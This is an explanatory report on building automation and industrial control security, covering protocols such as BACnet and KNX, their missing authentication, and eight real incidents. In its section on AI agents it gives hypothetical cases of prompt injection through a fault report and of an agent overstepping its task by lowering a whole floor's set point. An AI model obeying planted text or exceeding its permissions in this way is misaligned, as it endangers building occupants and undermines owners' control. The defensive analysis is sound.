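# AI agents and the security of building automation and industrial control networks

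## Building controls, industrial networks and software agents

A building automation system (BAS) is the network of computers that runs a building's heating, ventilation, cooling, lighting, door access and related services. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Factories, power stations, waterworks and railways also depend on OT. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles data such as mail, documents and payroll. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as a web browser. Agents now run on the phones and laptops that people carry into buildings, and the networks those devices join may connect, directly or through another device, to the building's equipment. The security questions are what an agent could do to that equipment, on purpose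 or by accident, and what would stop it.

### From the screen to the valve

To change a meeting room's temperature from 23 °C to 21 °C, an operator opens a web page on the management server, the computer staff use to monitor and command many controllers. The operator clicks on the room in a floor plan and types the new set point, the target the equipment works toward. The server sends the set point over the building's control network to a supervisory controller, which manages a group of smaller controllers and passes it to the one responsible for that room.

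A controller is a small computer that reads sensors and drives equipment (the industrial kind is called a programmable logic controller, or PLC). The meeting room's controller sits above the ceiling, on a metal box that admits cool air through a damper and can rewarm it with a hot-water coil. The controller compares the sensor's reading, 23, with the new target, 21, and gradually closes the valve on the coil. If the room stays too warm, it opens the damper further. The valve's motor has no network connection. It moves in proportion to the electric current it receives, commonly between 4 and 20 milliamps.

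The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the main US reference on the subject, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the sensor, controller and motor as a control loop. Operators and engineers adjust the loop's set points and control rules from outside it. The operator in the example therefore changes a number instead of moving the valve directly, and the controller keeps acting on that number until somebody changes it again.

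*UFC 4-010-06* (2023), the US Defense Department's criteria for securing building and utility controls, recommends that controllers work mostly from their own sensors and depend as little as possible on data from the network. A controller that works this way keeps a room comfortable when the server fails, but it can also keep applying a wrong set point long after the sender has disconnected.

Doors work similarly. A badge reader passes the credential to a door controller, the access control server approves or refuses it, and the controller releases the lock if it is approved. One supervisory controller can handle 60 to 100 smaller devices, on wiring segments of 20 to 30 each, according to the US General Services Administration's *O&M Guide to Building Monitoring and Controls Equipment Descriptions*, written for maintenance crews in federal buildings. One server usually serves several buildings.

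### How OT differs from IT

Office computers last three to five years. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, so a controller from a 2012 renovation may well still be running. Its maker gave it just enough memory and processing power for the job. Many such systems lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and have no spare capacity for adding them. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, trace the problem to the original purpose of the hardware: engineers designed it for isolated networks, where outside threats hardly figured. (The protocols have the same weakness, since many carry no proof of who sent a command.)

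Known flaws in OT also tend to stay unpatched for longer than they would in an office. An office worker can restart a laptop over lunch to install an update, but an unplanned stop in a continuous industrial process may ruin a batch or damage machinery. Owners therefore schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and owner have to test an update before anyone installs it. Some OT runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches.

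A wrong command to a valve or circuit breaker can also burst a pipe or injure someone. Restoring a backup can correct a wrong database entry, but not this physical harm. NIST therefore puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. This rules out some ordinary office practices, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords, which is sensible for email but dangerous when an operator is trying to answer an alarm.

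### What is particular about buildings

Most of this applies to buildings in a milder form. An office can usually do without ventilation for an hour, whereas a chemical reactor may not tolerate a minute without cooling. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that forces the process into a safe state when readings cross a limit. Office heating and cooling systems seldom have anything on that scale, although their boilers and fans have simpler cut-outs. The stakes also depend on the room, since the same model of controller might cool a lobby, a server room or an operating theatre.

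The bigger difference is who is responsible for the control network. A factory often belongs to the company that runs it, and control engineers look after its control network. In a rented office building, the landlord may own the equipment, a controls contractor may have installed it and a maintenance firm may operate it. The tenants' IT departments have no authority over any of it. Even on military bases, according to DoD, the controls contractor, not the IT organisation, generally installs the building's control network.

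Contractors also stay connected after installation. SERDP-ESTCP, a Defense Department research programme, reports that almost all facility control systems from 2005 onward use web technology and the Internet Protocol (IP), the addressing scheme of ordinary computer networks. Most also need remote access for maintenance, typically as part of the vendor's service agreement. In August 2026 NIST warned that the risk of cyberattack increases significantly as owners connect building controls to corporate networks and the cloud. Official guidance has developed more slowly for buildings than for industry. The 2023 NIST guide describes building automation in about a page, and NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes expanding the advice on building systems and on the use of AI in OT.

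### The layers of a control network

Engineers usually draw a control network as a stack, with physical equipment at the bottom and business computers at the top. The best-known version is the Purdue model, named after the university where it originated, which has levels from 0 to 5. SANS, a security training institute, labels level 0 as field devices, level 1 as local controllers and level 2 as local supervisory systems. Level 3 covers site-wide operations, and the levels above it belong to business IT. According to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is the Purdue Model for ICS Security?*, the model began as a way of organising operations, and security engineers adapted it later.

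NIST advises owners to set their firewalls so that only adjacent levels can connect. An office computer at Level 4 then has no direct path to a controller at Level 1, so an intruder would have to get through each boundary in turn.

DoD applies a similar picture to buildings, with different numbering:

| Level | What is there | Who usually installs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valve and damper motors, and other equipment without a network connection | Controls contractor |
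| 1 | Networked controllers that do not use IP | Controls contractor |
| 2 | Networked controllers that use IP, and the building's own control network | Controls contractor |
| 3 | The single connection point between that network and the site-wide one | Network staff, or the contractor under their oversight |
| 4 | Management server, operators' workstations, site-wide control network | The owner often supplies the network and computers; the controls vendor supplies the software |
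| 5 | Connections to outside networks | IT and communications staff |

This scheme puts the management server at Level 4, which is on the business side in the Purdue model, so a level number means little unless the scheme is known. Levels 1 and 2 are also more alike than they look. Their controllers do the same work, and in many product lines the hardware differs only in the part that connects to the network. That difference matters to an intruder because an attack on a Level 1 device has to suit a particular control protocol, while a Level 2 device uses the same addressing system as a laptop. Network attacks cannot reach Level 0 devices, but these devices can still do damage when a controller above them sends a bad command, such as one that keeps a valve open.

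The layers are connected by gateways, which are devices or programs that pass data or commands between two networks or protocols. Gateways let operators manage the building from one screen. They also mean that a controller with no direct internet connection may still receive commands that originated on the internet.

Lateral movement is going from one compromised or accessible machine to others on the same or connected networks. An intruder may break into a receptionist's computer only to reach other machines from it. The main structural defence is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed traffic between them. NIST points out that a firewall between zones does not stop lateral movement inside a zone, where conventional designs tend to trust everyone who has got in. The hard decisions in separating a building's networks are therefore how large to make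 the zones and which traffic to allow between them.

### An invented office tower

Imagine a 20-storey office tower with one large tenant. The tower does not exist, but its parts are ordinary ones.

| Part of the tower | What it does | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest Wi-Fi | Gives visitors' phones and laptops internet access | The landlord's internet supplier |
| Tenant office network | Connects work computers, printers and meeting-room screens | The tenant's IT department |
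| Contractor's remote connection | Allows the controls contractor to diagnose faults and change settings from its own office | The controls contractor |
| Management server | Holds floor plans, schedules, alarms and set points | The landlord's building manager |
| 120 controllers | Run the air, heating, cooling and lobby doors | The controls contractor |

Two of the 120 controllers are supervisory controllers, which communicate over IP. Each manages 59 field controllers over two-wire cable, slightly fewer than the range GSA gives. Most of the field controllers serve the air boxes above the ceilings. The others run the air handlers, pumps, chillers, boilers and doors.

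The management server has two network connections, one to the supervisory controllers and one to the tenant office network. The server needs the second because the tenant's office manager books evening cooling through a web page on it. The contractor's remote connection also ends at the server. Guest Wi-Fi should lead only to the internet, but it runs through the same switches as the tenant office network, so the separation between the two depends on how those switches are configured. The landlord, the tenant and the contractor each know their own part of this arrangement, but none has a drawing of the whole.

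### Agents and the three ways they can do harm

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for advice, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and the surrounding software that gives it tools. With access to the server's web page, an agent can use these tools to change the temperature of a meeting room, whereas a chatbot that is wrong about the temperature only misinforms someone.

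Few agents control industrial equipment on their own so far. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a firm that builds industrial control systems, wrote in July 2026 that most deployments still only monitored data and flagged anomalies for a person to review. They added that engineers and operators were trying out AI tools by themselves, often without clear rules from their organisations. An agent can also affect a control system without being part of it. In the tower, an assistant on a tenant's laptop is already on a network that leads to the management server.

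A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, networks, credentials and devices that an agent's processes can use. "Enforced" is the important word: an instruction telling the agent to keep away from the management server is a request, and a blocked connection is a boundary. NIST's call for advice includes the question of how, technically, to constrain an agent's environment, and it lists machinery and connected devices among the things with which agents interact. (What a sandbox has to guarantee in detail is a large question of its own.)

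Agents can do harm in three ways, and each calls for different defences.

Misuse occurs when an agent's user is malicious, as when a former employee with a grudge tells an agent to find a way to shut off the cooling on the old firm's floor. A sandbox on the user's own laptop offers little protection because the user can remove it. The defence has to come from the company that supplies the model, which can train it to refuse and can close the user's account, and from the building's operator, who can require proof of who is sending a command.

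An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that it wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a building manager asks an agent to summarise the week's fault reports, one of which contains a sentence planted by an outsider that orders the ventilation off, and the agent complies. Checking the user's identity would not help, because the user really is the manager. It would help to keep an agent that reads outside material away from tools that command equipment, or to require a person to approve any such command before it takes effect.

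An overreaching agent exceeds its task without being told to. For example, a tenant's employee might ask an agent to get a meeting room cooler by two o'clock. The room's thermostat allows an adjustment of only one degree, but the agent finds that it can open the management server's web page and lowers the set point for the entire floor. The employee meant no harm and no outsider planted instructions, so neither a refusal policy aimed at malicious requests nor a filter for planted text would catch the problem. Narrow permissions or a sandbox that blocked access to the server would prevent the change.

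NIST's call for advice similarly separates attacks through hostile data from the risk that an uncompromised model causes harm, for example by pursuing a goal its user did not intend. It leaves the deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks outside its scope. If all three agents reached the building's server through a valid login, its log would show a permitted user changing a setting in each case. Identifying the kind of failure would require the agent's own records, and in the tower those belong to the tenant, the former employee or an AI company, none of whom is accountable to the landlord.

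## Why building controllers obey devices they cannot identify

The tower's management server keeps a log with user names in it, but the controllers usually keep no such record. When the meeting room's new set point reaches the controller above the ceiling, the controller checks that the message has the right form and then acts on it. In a typical installation it does not check who sent the message, because the protocol, the set of rules by which the devices exchange data, includes no way to do so. The same message would have the same effect if it came from a faulty controller on the floor below, a laptop plugged into the control network, or an AI agent with access to that network, whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

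### How BACnet describes a building

BACnet is the most common protocol designed for buildings. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, published it in 1995 so that equipment from different makers could work together. *BACnet Secure Connect* (Fisher, Isler and Osborne, 2019), a white paper from the committee that maintains the standard, puts the number of installed devices at more than 25 million.

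BACnet represents a device as a collection of objects, each with a set of properties. The meeting room's temperature sensor is one object, and its properties include a name, a unit and a present value of 23. The set point, the on/off state of a pump, the weekly timetable for the ventilation and the controller itself are also objects. Most activity on the network consists of one device reading a property or writing a new value to it. When the operator lowers the set point to 21, the server writes one property of one object. BACnet also has services for setting a device's clock and for restarting it.

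A device finds others by broadcasting a query to the whole network. The others reply with their identifying numbers, and the device can then request each one's list of objects. This saves the contractor from entering an inventory by hand, but it also gives the inventory to anything else that sends the same requests. Broadcasts normally stop at the edge of a local network, so larger sites install devices that repeat them on other networks. In the teaching notes *BACnet Protocol*, Niedermaier (2026) warns that a badly configured repeater can expose the control network more widely than its owner intended.

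The inventory is easier to obtain than to understand. Verush (2026), in *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, describes working with a rack of training equipment at a hackathon in Thun, Switzerland. The object names led from a room to its lighting and then to a group of lamps, but the numbers in the protocol did not match the labels on the hardware, so Verush also needed the wiring diagrams and the labels to work out which lamps the group contained. On a network that treats every write as legitimate, a person or an agent could realistically write to the wrong object by accident.

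### Which command wins

Equipment often receives conflicting commands. At seven in the evening, the schedule may turn off a fan that an operator has just turned on, while the smoke-control system needs it to run. BACnet settles such conflicts with 16 priority levels, and the command at the lowest-numbered level takes effect. The first two levels are for life safety, and level 8 is for an operator's manual commands. A command stays at its level until a device replaces or withdraws it. When the command in effect is withdrawn, the one with the next-highest priority takes over.

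In Thun, Verush sent a command at level 8 to set a lighting object to 50 per cent, and the controller confirmed the update. But an earlier command at level 2, which took priority, already held the object at 100 per cent. The confirmation showed only that the controller had processed the request, not that the lights had dimmed. Claims about security tests on buildings should be read with this distinction in mind.

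However, the sender sets the priority number in its own message, and a controller that cannot identify senders cannot check whether a device was authorized to use that level. The scheme works well when all the devices are legitimate and their commands merely conflict.

### No proof of who is speaking

Messages in ordinary BACnet/IP, the version of BACnet for IP networks, carry a return address but no proof that it is genuine, and they are not encrypted. *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems* (2022) attributes most of the protocol's design weaknesses to these two gaps and cites an analysis of them from 2003.

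In an addendum to the standard, ASHRAE (2024) describes BACnet as fundamentally "a protocol for the free interchange of information". That design is sensible for sensor readings, since an air handler that needs the outdoor temperature should be able to get it from whichever device has a thermometer on the roof. But ordinary BACnet/IP handles a request to change a set point as freely as a request to read one.

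Some owners do have limited safeguards. ASHRAE notes that manufacturers have long offered their own, such as a list of permitted senders inside a controller, or a router that inspects messages and blocks some of them. These differ between manufacturers, so a landlord cannot assume that a building has them.

### BACnet Secure Connect, step by step

The committee responded with BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), which has been part of the standard since its 2020 edition. It changes how messages travel but leaves objects, properties and priorities as they were.

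If the tower's landlord moves the management server and the two supervisory controllers to BACnet/SC, the contractor first loads a certificate onto each device. The certificate is a small file, signed by an issuer the landlord has chosen, that proves the device belongs to the network. Each controller then connects to the hub, a device or program that directs the network's traffic. The hub and the controller check each other's certificates and encrypt the connection with TLS 1.3, which also protects web pages. A laptop without a certificate fails this check and cannot join the network.

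The server connects to the hub in the same way. When the operator changes the set point, the server sends the command to the hub over its encrypted connection. The hub decrypts the message, reads its destination, re-encrypts the message and forwards it to the right supervisory controller. If the hub fails, the devices connect to a standby. Two devices may connect directly to each other, but in the basic layout all messages go through the hub.

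This keeps outsiders on a shared network from reading the building's traffic, altering it or sending commands. It also suits IT departments, since the devices no longer need fixed addresses or network-wide broadcasts. The hub can be in the cloud. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a chain of large stores that a regional office manages through one cloud hub.

The most obvious limit of BACnet/SC is that it does not cover two-wire cable, which connects all of the tower's field controllers. The supervisory controllers would act as routers between the secure network and the old wiring. Fisher and colleagues say that such a router protects the cable from the IP side but not from someone with physical access to the cable. A router can also link BACnet/SC to an older BACnet/IP network, and a rogue device on the older network may then be able to send messages into the secure one.

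The hub is another weak point, because messages are not encrypted inside it. According to ASHRAE, a compromised hub or router could read, change or forge messages. Owners therefore have to patch and monitor the hub at least as carefully as the server, and a landlord who rents a cloud hub depends on the supplier to do so.

A device's certificate proves that it may join the network but does not specify what it may do there. ASHRAE's rationale for changing the standard again was that devices inside a BACnet/SC network "all have equal authority". If an intruder took over a lighting controller that had a valid certificate, the air handlers would accept its commands as readily as the server's.

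### Permissions for individual devices

The 2024 addendum addresses this problem through authentication (proving which device is asking) and authorization (deciding what that device may do). ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) announced it that November as revision 29 of the protocol.

For authentication, the certificate now contains the device's own number, which stays the same when the certificate changes or a technician replaces the hardware. This prevents a compromised device from claiming to be a different one, which it can still do on an ordinary BACnet/SC network.

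The addendum distinguishes open operations, such as reading a temperature, from protected ones, such as writing a command or changing a configuration. A device carries out a protected request only if a rule allows it. The rule can already be stored in that device, or the sender can present an access token, which is a permission signed by a separate server that the site's administrator has designated. The token works only for the device it was issued to, so a thief could not use a copy from another device.

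ASHRAE gives the example of a compromised VAV box, the type of air box above the tower's ceilings. The box could not issue commands across the building as though it were the operator's workstation, which is a large improvement. It could still send false readings to its air handler, and an air handler that acts on a false temperature will supply the wrong air.

The sender's identity must also stay attached to the message as it crosses the network. The administrator can require a direct connection for the most sensitive operations, or allow messages through hubs and routers that have permission to pass identities on. If an older hub without that permission forwards a message, the receiving side removes the identity but lets the message continue. The message then arrives without strong proof of its origin, and the receiver's rules determine whether the receiver acts on it. With even one old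 hub, an owner may have to choose between weakening those rules and having equipment ignore legitimate commands.

These measures identify devices, not the people or programs using them. If an agent opened the management server's web page with the office manager's login and lowered a set point, the controllers would receive an authenticated and authorized command from the server. Device permissions would stop an agent from commanding the controllers directly from a laptop, but the server has to limit what each of its users can do.

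### KNX, Modbus and LonWorks

Many buildings use other protocols, often alongside BACnet. KNX is an open standard for lighting, heating and blinds in homes and offices. Its designers intended it for local wiring and gave little thought to security. The 2022 review found that the version for IP networks relied heavily on protection from the surrounding network, and that none of the usual measures could fully secure it. Researchers proposed an encrypted extension as early as 2008.

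Modbus, which was developed for factories, is simpler than either. Its devices have numbered memory addresses instead of named objects, and a client reads or writes the value at an address. LonWorks, an older rival to BACnet, does include an optional check on the sender, but the check relies on a secret key that devices share.

| Protocol | Does the basic version authenticate the sender? | Does it encrypt? | Available upgrade |
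|---|---|---|---|
| BACnet/IP | No | No | BACnet/SC adds certificates and encryption; the 2024 addendum adds permissions for each device |
| KNX | Not for ordinary commands; a password can protect a device's configuration | No | KNX Secure authenticates and encrypts messages, either on the IP network or between individual devices |
| Modbus | No | No | Modbus/TCP Security adds certificates and encryption, on IP networks only |
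| LonWorks | Optional, with a shared key | No | Mostly protection from outside, such as an encrypted link between sites |

The password in the KNX row guards against unauthorised reprogramming, but in 2021 intruders set it on unprotected systems and locked the owners out.

A building's security also depends on its gateways. If a BACnet/SC network controls a Modbus chiller through a gateway, the certificates and encryption end at the gateway, and the chiller receives a plain Modbus command. The only evidence that the command came from the gateway is the cable connecting the two devices.

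### When the product is at fault

The weaknesses described so far are in the design. A controller that accepts a command from a device it cannot identify is working as its makers intended. Products also have ordinary bugs, which need different remedies, but news reports tend not to distinguish bugs from design weaknesses.

Installers use Niagara, a software framework from the Honeywell subsidiary Tridium, to build management servers and supervisory controllers that bring together equipment from many makers. Tridium's May security bulletin, *Update Your Niagara Software to Address Several Vulnerabilities* (2025), covers ten flaws that researchers at the security company Nozomi Networks found. Tridium's fixes included better handling of special characters in configuration files, stricter permission checks when users write files, and updated cryptographic settings.

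Sources disagree on how serious the flaws were. Tridium scored its flaws between 4.1 and 7.7 on a severity scale of 0 to 10. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerabilities in Niagara Framework Pose Global Risk to Smart Buildings* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reported scores of 9.8 for at least six of them. Tridium had given one of those six, a mistake in assigning permissions, a score of 6.5 because it assumed that an attacker already had local access and an account.

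The conditions needed for an attack support the lower scores. Nozomi, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical Flaws in Niagara Framework Threaten Smart Buildings and Industrial Systems Worldwide* (2025), said that the flaws were fully exploitable if a misconfiguration had turned off encryption for a network device, and that the attacker needed access to the same network. In the record of the permissions flaw at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported no evidence of exploitation as of the day of publication, judged that attackers could not automate exploitation, and rated the flaw's technical impact as partial. The flaws are still a risk in a tower where the server shares a network with a tenant's laptops.

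The remedy was an update, and Tridium also advised owners to review who had accounts, restrict physical access to network ports and use a protected connection for remote work. A further Tridium bulletin in July 2026, *Please Update Your Niagara Software to Address Program Module Vulnerability* (2026), described a flaw that let a user gain extra privileges. Tridium scored the flaw at 5.2 and again issued a patch. Niagara is not unusual. CISA's list of 29 July 2025 included advisories on a Samsung system for managing air conditioning and a Johnson Controls door controller, and its list of 9 September 2025 included one on ABB's Cylon Aspect building management system.

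The controllers below a fully patched server would still accept a command from any other device on their network, because these updates do not change how BACnet/IP works. Likewise, BACnet/SC would still deliver commands from a server whose permission checks had failed.

### How many systems are exposed

The number of devices that answer from the public internet is one measure of the problem. Scans by Xu and colleagues between 2015 and 2017 found about 11,000 BACnet devices and more than 20,000 that used Fox, Niagara's own protocol, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021).

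*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) gives a more recent count. Rodda and Mavroudis searched the records of a commercial service that contacts internet addresses and stores the replies, looking for 15 protocols, including BACnet, KNX and Modbus. They found 68,243 devices, with the largest concentrations in North America and Europe. The total covers factories, power networks and ships as well as buildings, so it does not show whether exposure of building systems has grown since 2017.

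The count could be too high or too low. Some of the devices were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the scanning service recognises only the more familiar kinds of honeypot. The service also misses devices with unusual network settings. A device that replied would not necessarily carry out a command from the internet.

Even so, the figure is small next to the number of controllers in use. If all 68,243 had been BACnet devices, they would have made up less than 0.3 per cent of the 25 million that Fisher and colleagues reported in 2019. The share that can be reached indirectly from the internet is certainly higher, because one exposed server or gateway can have hundreds of controllers behind it. But most controllers do not respond directly to internet traffic, so their safety depends on the machines and networks in between.

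Claroty, which sells security products for building management systems, analysed more than 467,000 building management devices inside 529 organisations, including property companies, retailers, hotels, data centres, hospitals and industrial firms. Its *State of CPS Security 2025* reports that 75 per cent of the organisations had devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers have already used somewhere, and that 69 per cent had devices with flaws that ransomware gangs had used.

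These are percentages of organisations, not devices. The average organisation in the sample had almost 900 devices, and one vulnerable device was enough to put an organisation in the 75 per cent. Security Magazine's *75% of Organizations’ Building Systems Affected by Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that only 2 per cent of devices in the worst-affected organisations were at the highest risk, combining a ransomware-linked flaw with an insecure internet connection.

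The number of organisations in that worst group is uncertain. Claroty's own summary (2025) puts it at 51 per cent of all 529 organisations studied, or about 270, while Security Magazine puts it at 51 per cent of those with exploited flaws, which would be about 200. Claroty also does not explain how it chose the organisations. Security vendors usually draw data from their own customers, who may well have larger and better-monitored networks than an ordinary office landlord. The study is therefore good evidence that old, known flaws persist in large organisations, but weak evidence about buildings in general.

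### Why secure versions spread slowly

BACnet's committee has worked on this problem for more than two decades. ACHR News' *Five BACnet Addenda Recommended for Public Review* (2006) reported on a proposal for encryption and authentication that had already been in development for more than four years. Fisher and colleagues later conceded that earlier attempts had differed from the approach used in the rest of IT and had struggled to win acceptance. BACnet/SC therefore uses the same certificates and encryption as the web. Permissions for individual devices were added 18 years after the 2006 proposal.

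Publishing a standard does not update the controllers already installed in ceilings, where old devices with little spare computing power stay in use for years. According to Niedermaier, the obstacles to BACnet/SC include the need for new hardware or firmware, slower performance, certificate management and the careful planning that mixed systems require.

Certificates may be the hardest of these for an ordinary building. Somebody has to issue, install and renew them, and revoke them when a device leaves the site. It is not obvious who would do this in the tower, since only the tenant has an IT department. If nobody renews a certificate before it expires, a controller could lose contact with the server, and the first sign might be a floor that no longer follows its schedule. A building manager could reasonably consider this more likely than an intrusion.

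Compatibility with older equipment also slows the move to authenticated commands. Because BACnet/SC works with all existing BACnet equipment, an owner can adopt it gradually. Chipkin's *What BACnet Secure Connect Is*, a software supplier's guide, describes connecting secure and older segments through a router as the normal approach. Few owners would buy a system that required them to replace everything at once. But the first new devices bring only part of the benefit, since anything on the older segments can still send unauthenticated commands there.

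Healthcare Facilities Today's *BACnet Secure Connect Interoperability Acceleration Program Launched* reported that BACnet International, the industry association, had set up a programme to teach suppliers how to build BACnet/SC into their products. Suppliers are not generally obliged to do so, because compliance with an ASHRAE standard is voluntary unless a law requires it. Niedermaier called adoption of BACnet/SC "limited" in January 2026 but gave no figure. The 25 million devices in the 2019 white paper are BACnet devices of every kind, not just those that use BACnet/SC.

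Most owners therefore keep the old protocols and put firewalls around them. Rodda and Mavroudis call this a "walled garden" and consider it pragmatic, because changing the equipment may cost too much. They also point out that it creates a single point of failure, because the devices behind the firewall have no defences of their own against someone who gets past it.

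## Incidents in smart buildings and their causes

This section describes eight incidents from 2013 to 2026. In four of them, the building's controls were directly reachable from the internet, with no firewall in between. In two others, including what is probably the most famous "building hack", the intruders never touched a building's equipment.

### Target and Johnson Controls

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. They used a login that Target had given to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in February 2014 that they had stolen the login with malware emailed to the contractor. Fazio said that it did not remotely monitor or control heating, cooling or refrigeration for Target, and that it used its data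 connection only for electronic billing, contract submission and project management. The login of any contractor that billed Target the same way would have worked as well, so people are wrong to cite the breach as a case of hacked air conditioning.

The intruders then reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card numbers. The evidence is strong for the stolen login and the theft but weaker for the route between them, which the public record does not fully explain. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared to have failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Krebs later obtained a confidential assessment by consultants whom Target had hired after the breach. The consultants had communicated with cash registers through a deli scale in a different store. The breach had no physical effect. Target removed the malware in mid-December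 2013 and in 2017 agreed to pay 47 states and the District of Columbia $18.5 million.

The same kind of theft could do more harm in the hypothetical office tower, where the contractor connects to the management server instead of a billing website.

Johnson Controls makes building management systems, door controllers and fire alarms, so a ransomware attack on the company in September 2023 raised fears for its customers' buildings. The company told US regulators that the attack had disrupted part of its internal IT and that the intruders had taken data. It restored its systems over the following weeks and put the cost in the last quarter of 2023 at $27 million. It said it had found no evidence of an effect on its building products, and there are no confirmed reports of a customer losing heating or door access. In letters to affected people in 2025, the company said the intruders had had access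 since February 2023, seven months before the ransomware appeared.

How the intruder first got in is less certain. The news site BleepingComputer reported that the breach began at the company's offices in Asia but did not explain how. CNN reported that the US Department of Homeland Security was checking whether the stolen files included floor plans and security details of its own buildings. A breach at a supplier can therefore expose this kind of information about a building without giving the intruder access to its controls.

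### Controls left on the open internet

In 2013 Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, researchers at the security company Cylance, found the building management system of Google's Wharf 7 office in Sydney on the public internet. It ran on Tridium's Niagara framework and lacked an available security update. The researchers obtained an administrator's password and could see floor plans, schedules and alarms. They told Google about the problem without operating the equipment, and did not report reaching its corporate network. Google confirmed their access and disconnected the system. Because Google and the researchers agree on the main facts, there is good evidence of access to the controls, but none of a physical effect.

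In late October and early November 2016, a denial-of-service attack disrupted heating in two apartment buildings in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. A flood of internet traffic overloaded the computers that controlled heating and hot water. The attacker did not have to log in or cross from one network to another. Valtia, the company that maintained the buildings, said the controllers kept restarting and so stopped running the heating. Its staff restored the service by limiting the traffic that could reach the controllers.

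Most of what is known about the Lappeenranta incident comes from Valtia's statements to the press. They support the account of the outage and its cause, but don't make clear whether the sender disrupted the heating deliberately or by accident. Requiring senders to prove their identity would not have been enough to prevent the outage, because a small controller can run out of capacity while rejecting messages. An AI agent could conceivably overload such a controller by querying it too often, even with no harmful intent.

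In 2021 intruders locked the owners of a German office building out of its KNX system. Limes Security, an Austrian company that helped with the recovery, described the case to the trade publication Dark Reading. The intruders got in through an unsecured internet connection to the control network. They erased the programming of about three-quarters of the building's several hundred devices, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controls, and set the devices' configuration password. Staff had to turn the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

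The intruders made no ransom demand, so the owner could not have paid for the password. Limes and other researchers eventually recovered it from the memory of one of the locked devices, and the engineering firm could then reprogram the rest. Limes had first-hand knowledge, but its account is hard to check because it did not name the building. The simple remedy was to take the control network off the internet and set the configuration password before an intruder could.

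### The fish tank in the casino

The most often told story about intruders using a building's connected devices to reach corporate data comes from Darktrace, which sells network monitoring. In 2017 it reported that a North American casino had installed a fish tank with internet-connected sensors that regulated temperature, feeding and cleanliness. The casino had tried to isolate the tank's traffic from the rest of its network. Darktrace noticed that the tank had sent about 10 gigabytes of data to a device in Finland that no other device at the casino had contacted.

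The better-known version dates from 2018, when Darktrace's chief executive, Nicole Eagan, told a business audience in London that the attackers had used the fish tank to get into the network, found a database of the casino's biggest gamblers and taken it out through the tank's thermostat. The first account described an unusual transfer of data but did not say that it contained a customer database. Darktrace said it had stopped the transfer. It has not named the casino, and no victim, court or regulator is known to have confirmed either version.

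The story is plausible, since the deli scale at Target shows how a minor device can give access to valuable systems. But the only source is a vendor describing an anonymous customer, and that vendor sells the product that detected the problem.

### Lviv's heating

In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating in freezing weather after intruders manipulated the controllers of a district heating company, which pipes hot water to many buildings. The case is therefore as much an industrial control incident as a building incident.

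The industrial security company Dragos published an analysis in July 2024, using information from Ukraine's security service. Dragos judged that the intruders had probably entered through an internet-facing router as early as April 2023, though it could not determine which flaw they had used. The network did not adequately separate the router from the management servers and the heating controllers, so the intruders could send the controllers unauthenticated commands over Modbus. The controllers began to report false measurements, the system malfunctioned and residents' radiators went cold. Restoring the heat took almost two days.

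The loss of heating is certain, but the entry point is Dragos's best assessment. Lviv is the only one of the eight cases with good evidence that intruders reached equipment through other machines and then caused physical harm.

### The French supermarkets

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from the French government's computer emergency team. Defrosting is a normal function that warms the cooling coils to melt the ice on them. The intruders set it to high temperatures, which ruined large amounts of food and started fires in at least 15 cases. The victims included Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché stores, several small butchers and an abattoir.

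The earliest counts were lower. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, relayed a broadcaster's estimate of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The security company Finite State said some units reached 50 °C (quoted in Security Buzz, *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed*, 2026).

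These controllers are similar to those in an office tower. The AK-SM series, one of the Danfoss product lines involved, includes models that manage a shop's heating, ventilation and lighting as well as its refrigeration. Shops use the controllers for remote maintenance, and the remote connection made the attack possible.

Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told a Senate committee on 21 October how the intruders got in. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*, he said the controllers were directly reachable from the internet, with no firewall or segmentation, and that only weak passwords protected their administration pages. He rejected the theory that the intruders had exploited recently published software flaws. Security Buzz wrote nine days later that the authorities had not established how the intruders got in.

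Strubel's account deserves more weight because ANSSI was handling the incident. It also fits the range of equipment involved. *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the October attack had also hit other makers' controllers, which a flaw in Danfoss software alone could not explain. Still, Strubel was summarizing hundreds of sites ten days after the event, and some intrusions may have happened differently.

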